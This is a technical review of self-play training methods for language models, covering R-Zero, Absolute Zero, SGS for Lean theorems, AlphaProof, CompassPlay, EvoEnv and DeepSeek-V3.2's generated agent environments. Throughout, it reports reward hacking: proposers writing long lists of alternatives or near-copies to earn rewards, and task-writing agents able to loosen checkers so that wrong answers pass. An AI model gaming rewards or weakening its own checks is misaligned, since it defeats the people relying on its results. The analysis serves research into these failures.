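R-Zero belongs to a larger family of methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all of these methods sharpen the model's initial distribution, making answers it already prefers more likely. For majority voting, let p be the probability of the most common answer and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current policy. The best policy under that reward gives the majority answer the probability

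p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose the model answers 12 to a question 60% of the time and 15 otherwise. With β = 1, the probability of 12 rises to 80% after one update, then to 92% and 97% after two more. Each real update goes only part of the way. The correct answer doesn't appear in the formula, so the same thing happens whether 12 is right or wrong. He and colleagues prove that the probability converges to 1, but they assume that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. The proof therefore mostly describes the mechanism, and the evidence that training will collapse comes from their experiments.

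In the main experiment, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, majority-vote rewards matched or beat rewards from the answer key, but then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. He and colleagues tuned five rewards of this type, but nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty at each token led to repetition.

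Training on single problems with a confidence reward changed the model's preferred answer in only 3 of 25 cases. In the other 22, the model just became more confident in its original answer.

Over 600 steps, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while training on 512 or more led to reward hacking. With 32 problems, the model drifted about half as far from its starting point as with 512, perhaps because it could memorise those answers without changing much else. Scores on other problems rose even when nearly all the majority answers in a set of 32 were wrong, so the gain presumably came from better use of what the model already knew, as with random rewards. The method is therefore useful for adapting a model to a small set of problems, but it offers no way to keep learning from more data.

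He and colleagues expect rewards based on outside checks to scale further, and they count Absolute Zero among these. Their own experiment supports this only indirectly, because the model checked its own solutions. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Two small Qwen models did much better with this self-checking reward than with a confidence reward. Checking accuracy dipped at around step 200 and then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. The result mainly shows that self-checking can work when checking is much easier than solving. The gains also depended on the prompt, since the 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, whereas a version trained to follow instructions improved with both.

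### Why the check matters more than the author

The main experiment by He and colleagues separates the source of the questions from the source of the reward. Both runs used the same existing problems, which came with an answer key. Only the run in which the model ignored the key and marked its own answers collapsed, so good questions didn't prevent the failure. In Absolute Zero, the model wrote the questions but Python marked the answers, and the larger models were still improving after hundreds of steps. Nobody has yet run Absolute Zero long enough to rule out a later decline, but it has so far avoided the failure that ended R-Zero's gains.

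A dull question with a correct answer mostly wastes computing, but a wrong answer teaches the model a mistake. If the model also writes the answer key, that mistake makes the next key worse. Checking answers by running Python breaks this cycle, because a program gives the same output at training step 500 as at step 1. It also rules out questions without an answer, since any program that passes the checks has an output. R-Zero had no such outside check, which partly explains the apparent problem with its proposer's questions.

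The drawback is that Absolute Zero can generate only problems about programs that Python can run, a narrower range than R-Zero's, which includes any question with a short answer.

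## Self-Guided Self-Play: a long run on formal theorems

Formal mathematics comes closer than Absolute Zero or R-Zero to combining sound verification with a wide range of tasks. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) use formal mathematics to study why language-model self-play stops improving. They argue that over a long run the proposer learns to earn its reward with needlessly complicated problems that teach the solver little. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a third role, a guide, to prevent this.

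### Theorems that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A proof is usually a series of commands, called tactics, that each change what remains to be proved. To prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic introduces "P and Q" as an assumption, and a second uses it to simplify the goal until nothing is left. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the finished proof.

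Lean's kernel can check a proof of any statement, so the proposer only has to write the statement, not an answer or tests. If the statement is false, no proof of it passes, so the solver wastes a few attempts but doesn't learn a wrong answer, whereas R-Zero's solver could. But Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. For example, a statement with contradictory assumptions has a valid proof whatever its conclusion.

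### Why a fixed list of theorems runs out

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a list of theorems soon runs short of successful proofs. In *STP*, the forerunner of SGS, Dong and Ma (2025) examined a prover that had solved about 11.4% of LeanWorkbook, a large set of problems translated from ordinary mathematical language. Of its 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements, 131 were correct, or about one in 19,000.

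STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) therefore adds a proposer. The proposer takes a theorem that the solver has already proved and a lemma from the proof, and writes a new theorem related to both. It then trains on the new theorems that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of attempts. The solver's proof also has to use the lemma, and a filter removes inelegant statements. The solver proved at least 47% of the proposed theorems, so it had far more successes to learn from. In the main run, which generated 241 million proofs, the solver proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method without a proposer.

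Dong and Ma wanted an algorithm that could improve indefinitely without more data. STP needed an elegance filter because difficulty and a valid proof weren't enough to keep the theorems useful, which was an early sign of trouble. Its proposals also start from theorems the solver can already prove, and the reward doesn't direct them towards theorems the solver can't prove.

### How SGS rewards the proposer

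SGS starts from a fixed list of target theorems. The solver, proposer and guide all begin as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on Lean with large-scale reinforcement learning. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at every target. For each target it has never proved, the proposer writes one simpler theorem that might help, and the solver makes eight attempts at that as well. The solver trains on its successful proofs, but only for theorems that it proved in half its attempts or fewer. The proposer trains separately, on the reward

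difficulty score × guide score

If the solver proves a proposed theorem in a share s of its attempts, the difficulty score is 1 − s. The score is 0 if the solver never proves the theorem, or if s is among the highest 30% in the round. The guide, whose weights stay fixed, scores the theorem as

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance to the target runs from 0 to 5, and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4. Redundancy is 1 if the theorem has assumptions it doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. The maximum guide score is 8, but the score is 0 if complexity is 3 or 4.

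Suppose the target is a problem from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Given a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 and a + b + c + d = 1, the task is to prove

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d < 1

The proposer might suggest first proving that a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d ≤ a² + b² + c² + d², which removes the variable exponents. DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof used the same intermediate step in its proof of the problem, which appears in the supplement to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

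If the guide gives this theorem 4 for relevance and 0 for both complexity and redundancy, its score is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the difficulty score is 0.75 and the reward is 5.25. If the proposer had copied the assumption a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d, which this inequality doesn't need, the guide score would be 6 and the reward 4.5. If it had added several unrelated alternatives ("or a > 3d, or b = 2c, or…"), the reward would be 0. All three versions would get the same difficulty score if the solver proved each of them twice, so only the guide score separates them.

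Bailey and colleagues wrote the guide's instructions by trial and error. During a long test run, they read the proposed theorems, looked for flaws and revised the instructions so that theorems with those flaws would score lower. They also had to fine-tune the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model produced a readable score only 54.7% of the time.

### The main run

The targets came from a public collection of school to undergraduate maths problems that a language model had translated into Lean. Bailey and colleagues removed the theorems that existing provers solved easily or could disprove. They drew 5,000 of the rest at random, then dropped those that GPT-5 mini judged impossible because of translation errors, which left 3,323. Some false statements may have survived, so even a perfect prover might not reach 100%.

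A target counts as solved once any attempt in any round has proved it. Bailey and colleagues fitted the usual sigmoid to this cumulative score, measuring compute by the number of generated outputs. They compared SGS with a baseline, the best of three reinforcement-learning methods that trained only on the targets, each with a tuned learning rate. SGS had a fitted ceiling of 67.1%, 7% higher than the baseline's, and it passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. STP did better than SGS at first but fell behind after about a million generations.

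After 6.3 million generations, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 does with four attempts per target. SGS had used about 1,900 generations per target, including those for proposed theorems. The larger model would also prove more with more attempts. The result shows that a small model can prove more theorems on a particular list by training on that list for long enough, but not that it has become the better prover.

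The run made more than 230 passes through the targets and generated over 6 billion tokens. That is many passes for language-model self-play, although the main STP run generated more tokens, 51.3 billion, on a much larger list of targets. The solver's success rate within eight attempts rose throughout, so it wasn't forgetting earlier proofs as it learned new ones.

For the last 300 targets that SGS solved, the solver started proving the theorems proposed for a target shortly before it proved the target itself. This is what should happen if the proposed theorems are stepping stones. But it would also happen if the solver were improving at, say, inequalities in general, since it would usually prove the easier theorem first.

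### What went wrong without each part

When Bailey and colleagues removed only the guide, the proposer drifted towards conclusions that were long lists of alternatives. Fewer than 10% of conclusions in the original targets contain an "or". Without the guide, the share rose above 80%, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. With the guide, both the share and the length stayed close to those of the targets.

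This collapse makes sense under a reward for difficulty alone. A list of alternatives is true if any one of them is true, so it is easy to write one that has a proof. The solver still has to find the right alternative, which probably keeps its success rate low. The proposer in this run produced more solvable theorems than the full method did, but the solver proved fewer targets.

Another version hid the targets from the proposer. The proposer was prompted to write an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics, and its reward was the difficulty score. It wrote many theorems that were hard for the solver, but the solver proved no more targets than the baseline. Although this version also lacked the guide, removing the guide alone did little harm, so most of the loss must have come from hiding the targets.

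A frozen proposer that could see the targets did better than the baseline but worse than the version without a guide. The solver gradually learned to prove the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, and fewer useful ones were left.

The solver's training method also affects the proposer. Bailey and colleagues tried CISPO, a relative of GRPO that had reached higher ceilings than its rivals in experiments by Khatri and colleagues. Under CISPO, the solver's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, fell quickly. A solver that writes almost the same proof every time will tend to succeed on all eight attempts or fail on all eight. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the fitted ceiling was about the same as for CISPO without a proposer. The main method avoided this. A bonus for variety or a KL penalty might make CISPO work, but Bailey and colleagues didn't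 test either.

Chae and colleagues had seen a milder loss of variety in Absolute Zero. In SGS, the loss was severe enough to stop the proposer from learning, even though Lean was still checking every proof correctly.

### How much the guide adds

Without the guide, the fitted ceiling was 65.5%, or 1.6 points lower. To test how stable such estimates are, Bailey and colleagues refitted the SGS curve 100 times, each time to a random half of the data, and the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. Leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered the ceiling by 1.6%, as much as removing the guide did. These tests cover only the fitting of one run, and results could vary more if the whole experiment were repeated with different random choices.

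The version with the guide was ahead throughout training, which is better evidence than the ceilings. The change in the proposed theorems is far too large to be noise, so the guide clearly prevents the collapse. It is much less certain how many more theorems the solver proves as a result. A longer run might show a larger gap, since the damage appeared only after about 4 million generations.

Bailey and colleagues also report that SGS solved almost 10%, or roughly 130, of the 1,346 targets that the baseline never proved. Counting only targets that the baseline failed to prove makes the difference look bigger than it is. Suppose 200 theorems each have an even chance of being proved in a given run. The baseline proves about 100, and a second run of the same baseline would prove about 50 of the rest, so the comparison would show 50 against 0 for two identical methods. SGS also had 8 million generations,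 while the baseline had 4 million. Running the baseline again, for 8 million generations, would show how many of the 130 theorems needed self-play.

People's choices matter more here than the name "self-play" suggests. People wrote the original problems, and the run in which the proposer couldn't see them gained nothing. The guide penalises long lists of alternatives because people noticed them in a test run, and it might need another revision if the proposer found another trick. The model supplied thousands of intermediate theorems in each round of early training, along with their proofs, all of which would have been very expensive to commission.

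### AlphaProof's problem variants

AlphaProof had already used model-written theorems to reach difficult targets, on a much larger scale. A proof doesn't create new problems to work on, as a game of Go does, so Hubert and colleagues trained a Gemini language model to translate about a million existing problems into some 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so it can learn even from mistranslated problems. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (days of work by one of Google's AI chips), more than the 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

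AlphaProof trains further on each of the hardest problems. Gemini writes simpler cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems for each target, following examples from a curated set of 791. Ordinary programs add more variants, bringing the total to hundreds of thousands of statements per target. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the target and its variants until it finds a proof or runs out of compute. Like the frozen proposer in the SGS experiments, Gemini doesn't learn from the results, but it writes far more theorems for each target.

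At the 2024 IMO, this method solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of training. On past IMO problems, again without geometry, the results were:

| Method | Compute per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

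The last row used 1,000 times as much compute as the longest search. Between the first two rows, each tenfold increase in search added about 4 points. At that rate, search alone would have reached about 56% with the last row's compute. Search may well have levelled off before then, and Hubert and colleagues describe the variants as unlocking problems that more search can't solve. But without a search of the same size for comparison, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the variants. The variants also helped unevenly. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of number theory problems but only 20.3% of combinatorics problems.

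### CompassPlay: rewarding the direction of learning

SGS relies on a model's opinion of which theorems will help. *CompassPlay* (2026), published in September, replaces this opinion with a measurement. Training on a proof moves the solver's weights in some direction, given by the gradient g. Training on a reference proof would move them in another direction, g_ref. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

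cos(g, g_ref) = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The cosine is 1 if both proofs push the weights in the same direction, 0 if the directions are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite. If it is positive, a small enough training step on the new proof also makes the reference proof more likely. Two theorems that the solver proves equally often can therefore earn different rewards.

The Lean experiment used the same 3,323 targets and starting model as SGS. Unlike in SGS, the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the solver's proof was the reference. The easiest way to match the reference was to copy the theorem. By round 75, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, and in an earlier sample 77.5% were identical apart from the names. Multiplying the reward by a novelty score, based on how few words and symbols the proposal shared with the theorem the proposer saw, brought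 copying below 0.5%.

With the novelty score, *CompassPlay* solved 2,031 targets in 150 rounds, and a proposer trained on difficulty alone solved 2,010. Each method had only one run, so the 21-theorem lead could be chance. The headline result is that *CompassPlay* needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to reach 2,010. But progress was so slow by then that even a small lead in theorems produces a large saving in time. *CompassPlay* reached 2,010 after 93 rounds and added only 21 more theorems in the next 57.

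*CompassPlay* also tested its reward in Absolute Zero's coding set-up, using 32 maths problems and their solutions as the reference. Over three runs, this reward scored 1.5 points higher than Absolute Zero's difficulty reward on coding benchmarks and 2.7 points higher on maths. The standard deviation of its average score across those runs was 2.9 points in maths and 0.2 in coding, so the coding result is more reliable. A single run that never trained the proposer scored 48.0% in maths, about the same as the 47.7% with the difficulty reward. Absolute Zero's own experiments also found little benefit from training the proposer on difficulty.

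### Growth without a list of targets

Bailey and colleagues write that, in principle, nothing bounds what self-play can learn. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out conditions under which this would be true for theorems. They treat all theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any prover of a given type would succeed on both at about the same rate. The key condition is that, for every finite group of theorems, a large enough share of its members' links lead outside the group. A proposer can then step at random from known theorems to their neighbours. If training also generalises reliably to theorems like those in the training set, the number of theorems the solver can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

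Such growth can be worthless, because sums like 317 + 485 = 802 supply endless theorems, and a prover could learn longer and longer ones without getting any better at geometry. Chen and Li therefore suggest also counting the theorems that lie within a few steps of those the solver knows, which favours knowledge spread across many areas. The SGS experiments show why this matters, since the proposer that never saw the targets kept finding hard theorems that didn't help with any of them.

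SGS gets its direction from the list of targets, so someone has to supply a new list once the solver has proved what it can. This is easy for competition problems, but Hubert and colleagues note that research mathematics also needs new concepts, and that how to give a machine a sense of which ideas are interesting remains an open question. Bailey and colleagues expect the hardest targets to require a guide that learns, even when the list is fixed. They suggest training the guide to favour the kinds of theorem that the solver learned shortly before it proved a target.

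## EvoEnv: a model that writes its own training environments

In Absolute Zero and SGS, the proposer writes tasks one at a time. An RLVE-Gym environment is more useful because one program generates fresh problems at any difficulty, but people wrote those programs. In EvoEnv, which Shi and colleagues at Tencent published in May 2026, the model writes these programs itself, then trains on the problems they generate.

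*ReSyn (2026)* had already trained models on synthetic environments with verifiers written in code. In EvoEnv, the model being trained writes the environments itself, and it can have as few as 4 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues found that even leading models wrote unreliable environments, so most of the method consists of ways to catch mistakes.

### A program that plants a solution

Shi and colleagues print a complete environment for the subset-sum problem, in which the solver has to find numbers in a list that add up to a target. At difficulty d, the list has 8 + 4d numbers. The program draws a few random numbers from 1 to 50, adds them up to get the target, fills the list with more random numbers and shuffles it. At difficulty 0, it might draw 7, 19 and 30, which make 56, and show the solver this list:

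23, 7, 46, 12, 30, 4, 41, 19

The scorer checks that the solver's numbers add up to 56 and are all in the list. The answer 7, 19, 30 scores 1. The answer 7, 7, 12, 30 also adds up to 56, but it scores 0 because the list has only one 7.

In other environments, the program computes the answer by running an algorithm, as in RLVE-Gym's sorting environment.

An environment can also be easier than it looks. Subset-sum is hard in general only when the numbers are large, and here they never exceed 50. At difficulty 3, the 20 numbers have about a million subsets but at most 1,000 different totals, so a target often has hundreds of solutions, and longer lists give even more solutions per target.

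### From candidate to training pool

Training starts from ten seed environments, which include sorting, packing a knapsack and finding the critical links in a network. At each step, the model sees some existing environments as examples and writes 128 new candidates. Ordinary code then tests each candidate at five levels:

| Level | What the candidate must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Be readable as Python and contain the expected functions |
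| 2 | Generate, display and score problems without crashing |
| 3 | Give the same problem and answer for the same random seed |
| 4 | Give varied problems for different seeds and difficulties |
| 5 | Accept its own reference answer and reject altered or malformed ones |

If a candidate passes all five, the model attempts eight of its problems, once each. The candidate stays out of the training pool if the model solves none or all of them, or if the candidate is too similar to an earlier environment. To measure similarity, a small separate model turns the question's wording and the program's code into vectors, which the training code compares with those of earlier environments.

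The proposer's reward combines these measurements. Candidates that fail at any of the first three levels lose between ¼ and 1 point. Those that pass all five gain up to 1 point, with the maximum when the solver's success rate is 30%. Shi and colleagues chose a target below 50% because environments the solver can solve half the time soon become too easy for it. The novelty bonus is 1 minus the similarity, multiplied by a weight that rises from 2 to 5 when recent environments are repetitive. At a similarity of 0.7, the bonus is between 0.6 and 1.5, so novelty can add more to the reward than difficulty does. Candidates that fail at level 3 can also receive the bonus, which can make their total reward positive.

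Every ten steps, the training program retires environments that the solver has used for five passes, whether or not the solver has mastered them. Retired environments can still serve as examples for the proposer. The program keeps an original seed if retiring it would bring the seeds' share of the pool below a fifth.

### Why the review stays out of the reward

The five levels mostly test whether a program is internally consistent. A program could pass them all even if its problem statement specifies the shortest route and its code computes a different one. The model therefore also reviews each candidate's code three times, along with a sample problem and its answer, and a single rejection keeps the candidate out of the pool.

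The reviewer's verdict doesn't affect the proposer's reward. If it did, training would favour any code that passed review, including code with bugs the reviewer tends to miss.

The drawback of leaving the review's verdict out of the proposer's reward is that the proposer still earns rewards for faulty environments that the review rejects. Suppose an environment's answer key is right for only 30% of its problems. A solver that answers every problem correctly will score 30%, and the proposer will get the full reward for difficulty. R-Zero's proposer drifted towards invalid questions under a similar incentive. EvoEnv's review does keep most faulty environments away from the solver.

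Shi and colleagues audited the reviewer on 79 environments that had passed all five levels, using a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as the reference. GPT-5.4 found bugs in 35 of them, so with the mechanical checks alone, 44% of the accepted environments would have been faulty. One review by the 4-billion-parameter model caught only 12 of the 35. With three reviews and the one-rejection rule, the model caught 30 faulty environments, missed 4 and wrongly rejected 5. These counts include only 34 faulty environments, a small inconsistency in the paper. Of the 44 environments that passed review, 9% were faulty. Three independent reviews that each caught 34% of the faulty environments would together catch about 71%, so the audit's 88% (30 of 34) may be partly due to luck.

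The reviewer was weakest on bugs that span several functions, such as a setting that affects the answer but never appears in the question. It also missed subtle faults in how a program generates its data, such as removing links from a network at random until some points are cut off. Shi and colleagues argue that the eight-problem test catches what the reviewer misses, but it only catches bugs that make the solver fail or succeed every time. If a bug spoils 30% of the problems and the solver gets all the others right, the environment has a 94% chance of passing.

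An experiment on a loop like Absolute Zero's suggests how much these leaks matter. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the output of programs it had written. When they admitted programs to the training pool only if they ran and gave the same output twice, training was stable with every reward they tried, even one for agreement between the solver's own answers. Without this filter, accuracy fell below 1% with every reward. Even runs that graded answers against Python's output failed, because the pool filled with programs whose output was ambiguous.

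Pu and colleagues then used the agreement reward while letting in a fixed share of the invalid programs. Accuracy was 67% when none got in, 65% when 20% did, and 0.4% when 40% did. EvoEnv's review let through 4 of 34 faulty environments, or 12%, which would be below the 20% to 40% range where accuracy fell sharply. The comparison is rough because the faults and rewards differ. In Pu and colleagues' experiment, the agreement reward had already begun to diverge from true accuracy when 5% of the invalid programs got in, well before test scores fell.

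### Results on three models

Shi and colleagues trained three models for 100 steps each and tested them on eight benchmarks in maths, science and programming. The table gives the average scores, with R-Zero and two kinds of fixed training material for comparison.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | Public maths problems | Hand-written environments | EvoEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.2 | 47.8 | 45.8 | 50.3 | 53.1 |
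| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.4 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 74.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 71.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

Only EvoEnv improved all three. The hand-written environments came from RLVE, and the public problems were a standard set of about 17,000. Shi and colleagues emphasise the Thinking model, which was already strong. They think such a model stops benefiting from fixed material but continues to benefit from an environment pool that changes with it.

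The gains are modest, and some of the evidence is noisy. Three of the eight benchmarks had only one test run. One of these, AMC 2023, has 40 problems, and three more correct answers there account for 0.9 points of Nemotron's 2.2-point gain. The paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated training runs.

A limit on response length during training may also explain the losses from fixed material. The published training settings limit responses to about 16,000 tokens, while the tests allowed up to 128,000. Thinking models often need long responses for competition problems. If the same limit applied to the comparison runs, training on hard maths would have penalised long reasoning, and the model may have learned to stop too soon. EvoEnv's problems may need shorter responses. Repeating the comparison with a higher limit would show whether the fixed material caused the losses.

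Fixed, hand-written environments clearly don't always fail. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models on the RLVE environments for 400 steps, and their average scores rose by 2.8 to 3.9 points. One of the three, an 8-billion-parameter model, trained in thinking mode. These models did have more room to improve on their benchmarks than the Thinking model had on Shi's.

EvoEnv's training curves are better evidence that its environments are useful. As the Instruct model trained, its average score on its own environments fell from 0.88 to 0.61. Either harder problems or a growing share of broken ones would cause this. Over the same period, the model's accuracy on 50 unseen hand-written environments rose from 72.4% to 80.4%, which suggests that most of the new problems were sound. A model trained on a fixed pool stayed near 72%.

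### Variety and the length of the run

Shi and colleagues tested the two parts of the proposer's reward on the Thinking model. Across seven benchmarks, the full method gained 2.4 points. The gain fell to 0.5 points without the rewards for validity and difficulty, and to 0.6 without the novelty bonus. Much of the drop from removing the novelty bonus came from the science and programming benchmarks, which had one test run each. The paper reports no run without the code review or with a frozen proposer, so it doesn't show how much the review or the proposer's training contributes.

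The Instruct run added 840 environments to the pool, out of about 12,800 candidates at the published settings. Shi and colleagues sort them by features such as "graph" or "counting" and find 45 distinct types. But 68% of the new environments involve number theory, and the examples in the paper have names like PrimePartition, PrimeGCDChain and SubsetCycleGCD_PrimeChain. Combining old ingredients in a new order changes the wording and code, and the novelty bonus rewards that difference. *R-Diverse (2026)* describes this problem in self-play systems like R-Zero, where questions can vary on the surface but require nearly the same reasoning.

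SPADE gives its model ideas from outside by including passages from 15,000 maths and science documents in the prompts it uses to write multi-turn games. The 30-billion-parameter model raised its average score from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 for the hand-written environments. Without the documents, the best score was 53.5, and at one point the model wrote the same maze game 41 times in a row. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but removed both the proposer's training and its record of past games, the score fell to 40.5, well below the untrained model's.

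EvoEnv's run may have been too short to expose this kind of collapse. At the published settings, the solver made 51,200 attempts in 100 steps, about 1% of R1-Zero's total. In SGS, the damage from removing the guide appeared only after about 4 million generations. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain (2026)* notes that self-play systems often level off or collapse after a few rounds. Even with their strictest filter, Pu and colleagues saw fast learning for 160 steps, slower learning until step 440, and then none. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the pool.

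People supplied EvoEnv's ten seeds, four of them adapted from a programming-contest archive. They also designed the program interface, the five levels of checks and the review instructions, and chose the 30% target and the similarity limit. The definition of novelty may matter most in a long run, because it determines which changes the proposer is rewarded for. The algorithms that the model turned into environments came from its pretraining.

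### Whether the solve–verify gap lasts

Shi and colleagues argue that the gap between solving and verifying is stable, so rewards can stay informative as the model improves. The argument is strongest for algorithms that a model can code but can't reliably carry out in words, because the environment can give the model longer inputs as it improves.

The solve–verify gap can therefore last, but the practice may become less valuable, since RLVE's multiplication experiment showed how little a model learns from a single procedure. To keep learning new skills, the model needs new kinds of environment, which the gap doesn't provide.

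If the solver can run code, as many working agents can, this form of the gap closes, because the solver can write the same sorting program as the proposer. Some problems with planted solutions also become easy. For the subset-sum lists above, a short program can build a table of reachable totals and find an answer almost instantly. With 300 numbers of 90 digits each, no known method would finish in a useful time, but then the solver would never succeed and so would learn nothing. The useful problems lie in between, where a better method gets a better result, as in scheduling deliveries or packing a warehouse.

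In *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026) made hard tasks for agents that can run any program. Their system edits existing environments to add steps, present an unfamiliar situation or require a rarer skill. In each new version, a reference solution must pass and doing nothing must fail. After repeated large edits, the success rates of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to zero. Two Qwen models gained 14.4 and 18.0 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, after 200 training steps on successively harder versions.

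Models can therefore still write useful tasks for solvers that run code, but Fan and colleagues needed a lot of human help. Only 127 of the 47,678 public environments they collected passed their checks for quality and difficulty, so they added newly generated ones to reach 500 starting points. During development, people inspected the edited environments and turned each fault they found into a new rule for the automatic reviewers.

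Programs can't score some kinds of valuable work. Shi and colleagues say that their results don't extend to open-ended judgement, human preferences or long physical simulations. Planting an answer can help with some of this work. For example, a model could write a contract, hide an unfavourable clause in it and check whether the solver finds it. But the solver would only practise on the kinds of clause the model could already write, and an experienced lawyer is also valuable for noticing unfavourable clauses that nobody planted.

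## DeepSeek-V3.2: generated environments for tool-using agents

In EvoEnv, the solver reads a puzzle and writes one answer. An agent takes many actions, such as searching a database or issuing a refund, and each action can change the result of the next. A model that generates training material for agents has to produce tools and stored data as well as questions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), the report on a production model, describes how DeepSeek did this.

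### Real and generated parts of the training set

The report advertises more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts, but most of the prompts have nothing to do with those environments.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Generated |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real | From existing material |
| Calculating with code | 5,908 | Real | From existing material |
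| General tool use | 4,417 | Generated | Generated |

All 1,827 generated environments belong to the last row, which makes up 5% of the tasks. Each has two or three tasks on average.

The software tasks came from GitHub, where people had already written the code, the bug fixes and the tests. Bug reports there often link to the change that fixed the bug, and DeepSeek collected millions of these pairs. An agent then installed the software needed to run the code. DeepSeek kept an environment if the fix made at least one failing test pass and caused no passing test to fail.

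For the search tasks, one agent explored an obscure subject online and wrote a question and answer. Several other agents then tried the question. DeepSeek kept it only if a checking agent confirmed the original answer and found all the others wrong. This selects hard questions, but correct attempts also look wrong when the original answer is wrong, so the method relies heavily on the checking agent to catch such errors.

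### How an agent builds a general task

The agent starts with a category, such as travel planning, and a sandbox that has a command line and a search tool. It finds or generates data and stores it in a database. It then writes a set of functions that serve as tools for that database.

Next, the agent writes a simple task and two Python programs, one to solve the task and one to check the answer. The solution program can use only the tools and ordinary logic. It can't read the database directly, so if it works, a solver with the same tools can complete the task. If the checking program rejects the solution's answer, the agent edits either program until the answer passes. The agent then makes the task harder, updates both programs, adds tools if needed, and repeats the process.

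If the solution and checker agree, at least one answer is guaranteed to pass, but both programs can contain the same mistake. Shared mistakes are the most common fault in *K2-Horizon*'s broken tasks. Because the agent can also edit the checker, it can make a wrong solution pass by loosening the check.

DeepSeek then trained on thousands of these tasks and kept those that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. A task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing this filter. The filter removes tasks whose checker rejects every answer, but tasks whose checker accepts wrong answers pass easily.

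### A three-day trip from Hangzhou

In the report's example, a user wants an itinerary for 1 to 3 October 2025, starting from Hangzhou. No city, hotel, restaurant or attraction may appear twice, and everything must be in the city where the user is staying that day. On the second day, further rules depend on the price of the hotel:

| Hotel (yuan per night) | Two restaurants | Attraction ticket |
|---|---|---|
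| 800 or more | Both rated at least 4.0, under 350 yuan in total | Under 120 yuan |
| 500 to 800 | At least one rated 4.0 or higher | Under 180 yuan |
| 200 to 500 | At least one rated 3.2 or higher | No limit |

The solver's tools do things like list a city's hotels, look up an attraction's details and submit the finished plan.

Suppose the solver picks a 900-yuan hotel, a 160-yuan lunch, a 180-yuan dinner and a 100-yuan attraction, with both restaurants rated 4.2. The meals cost 340 yuan, so the plan passes. With a 200-yuan dinner, the meals would cost 360 yuan and the plan would fail, although the same meals would be allowed with a 600-yuan hotel.

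DeepSeek presents this as a task that is hard to solve and easy to check. With ten cities that each have 20 hotels, 20 restaurants and 20 attractions, there would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ possible itineraries, and checking one would take a few dozen lookups. But the solver can avoid searching through them by, for example, choosing a 400-yuan hotel for the second day, after which it needs only one restaurant rated 3.2. The difficulty comes more from calling the right tools, keeping track of what the plan already includes and applying the correct rule. Agents need practice at these skills too, but the number of itineraries is a poor measure of how hard they are.

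### How hard the tasks were

DeepSeek gave 50 of the general tasks to V3.2-Exp, the earlier version it had used to generate them, and to three leading models of the time.

| Model | Solved in 1 attempt | In 2 | In 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 12% | 18% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 51% | 65% | 74% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 62% | 75% | 82% |

V3.2-Exp could therefore write tasks that it usually failed. With 50 tasks, the standard errors are up to about 7 points, but the gaps between V3.2-Exp and the other models are too large to be chance.

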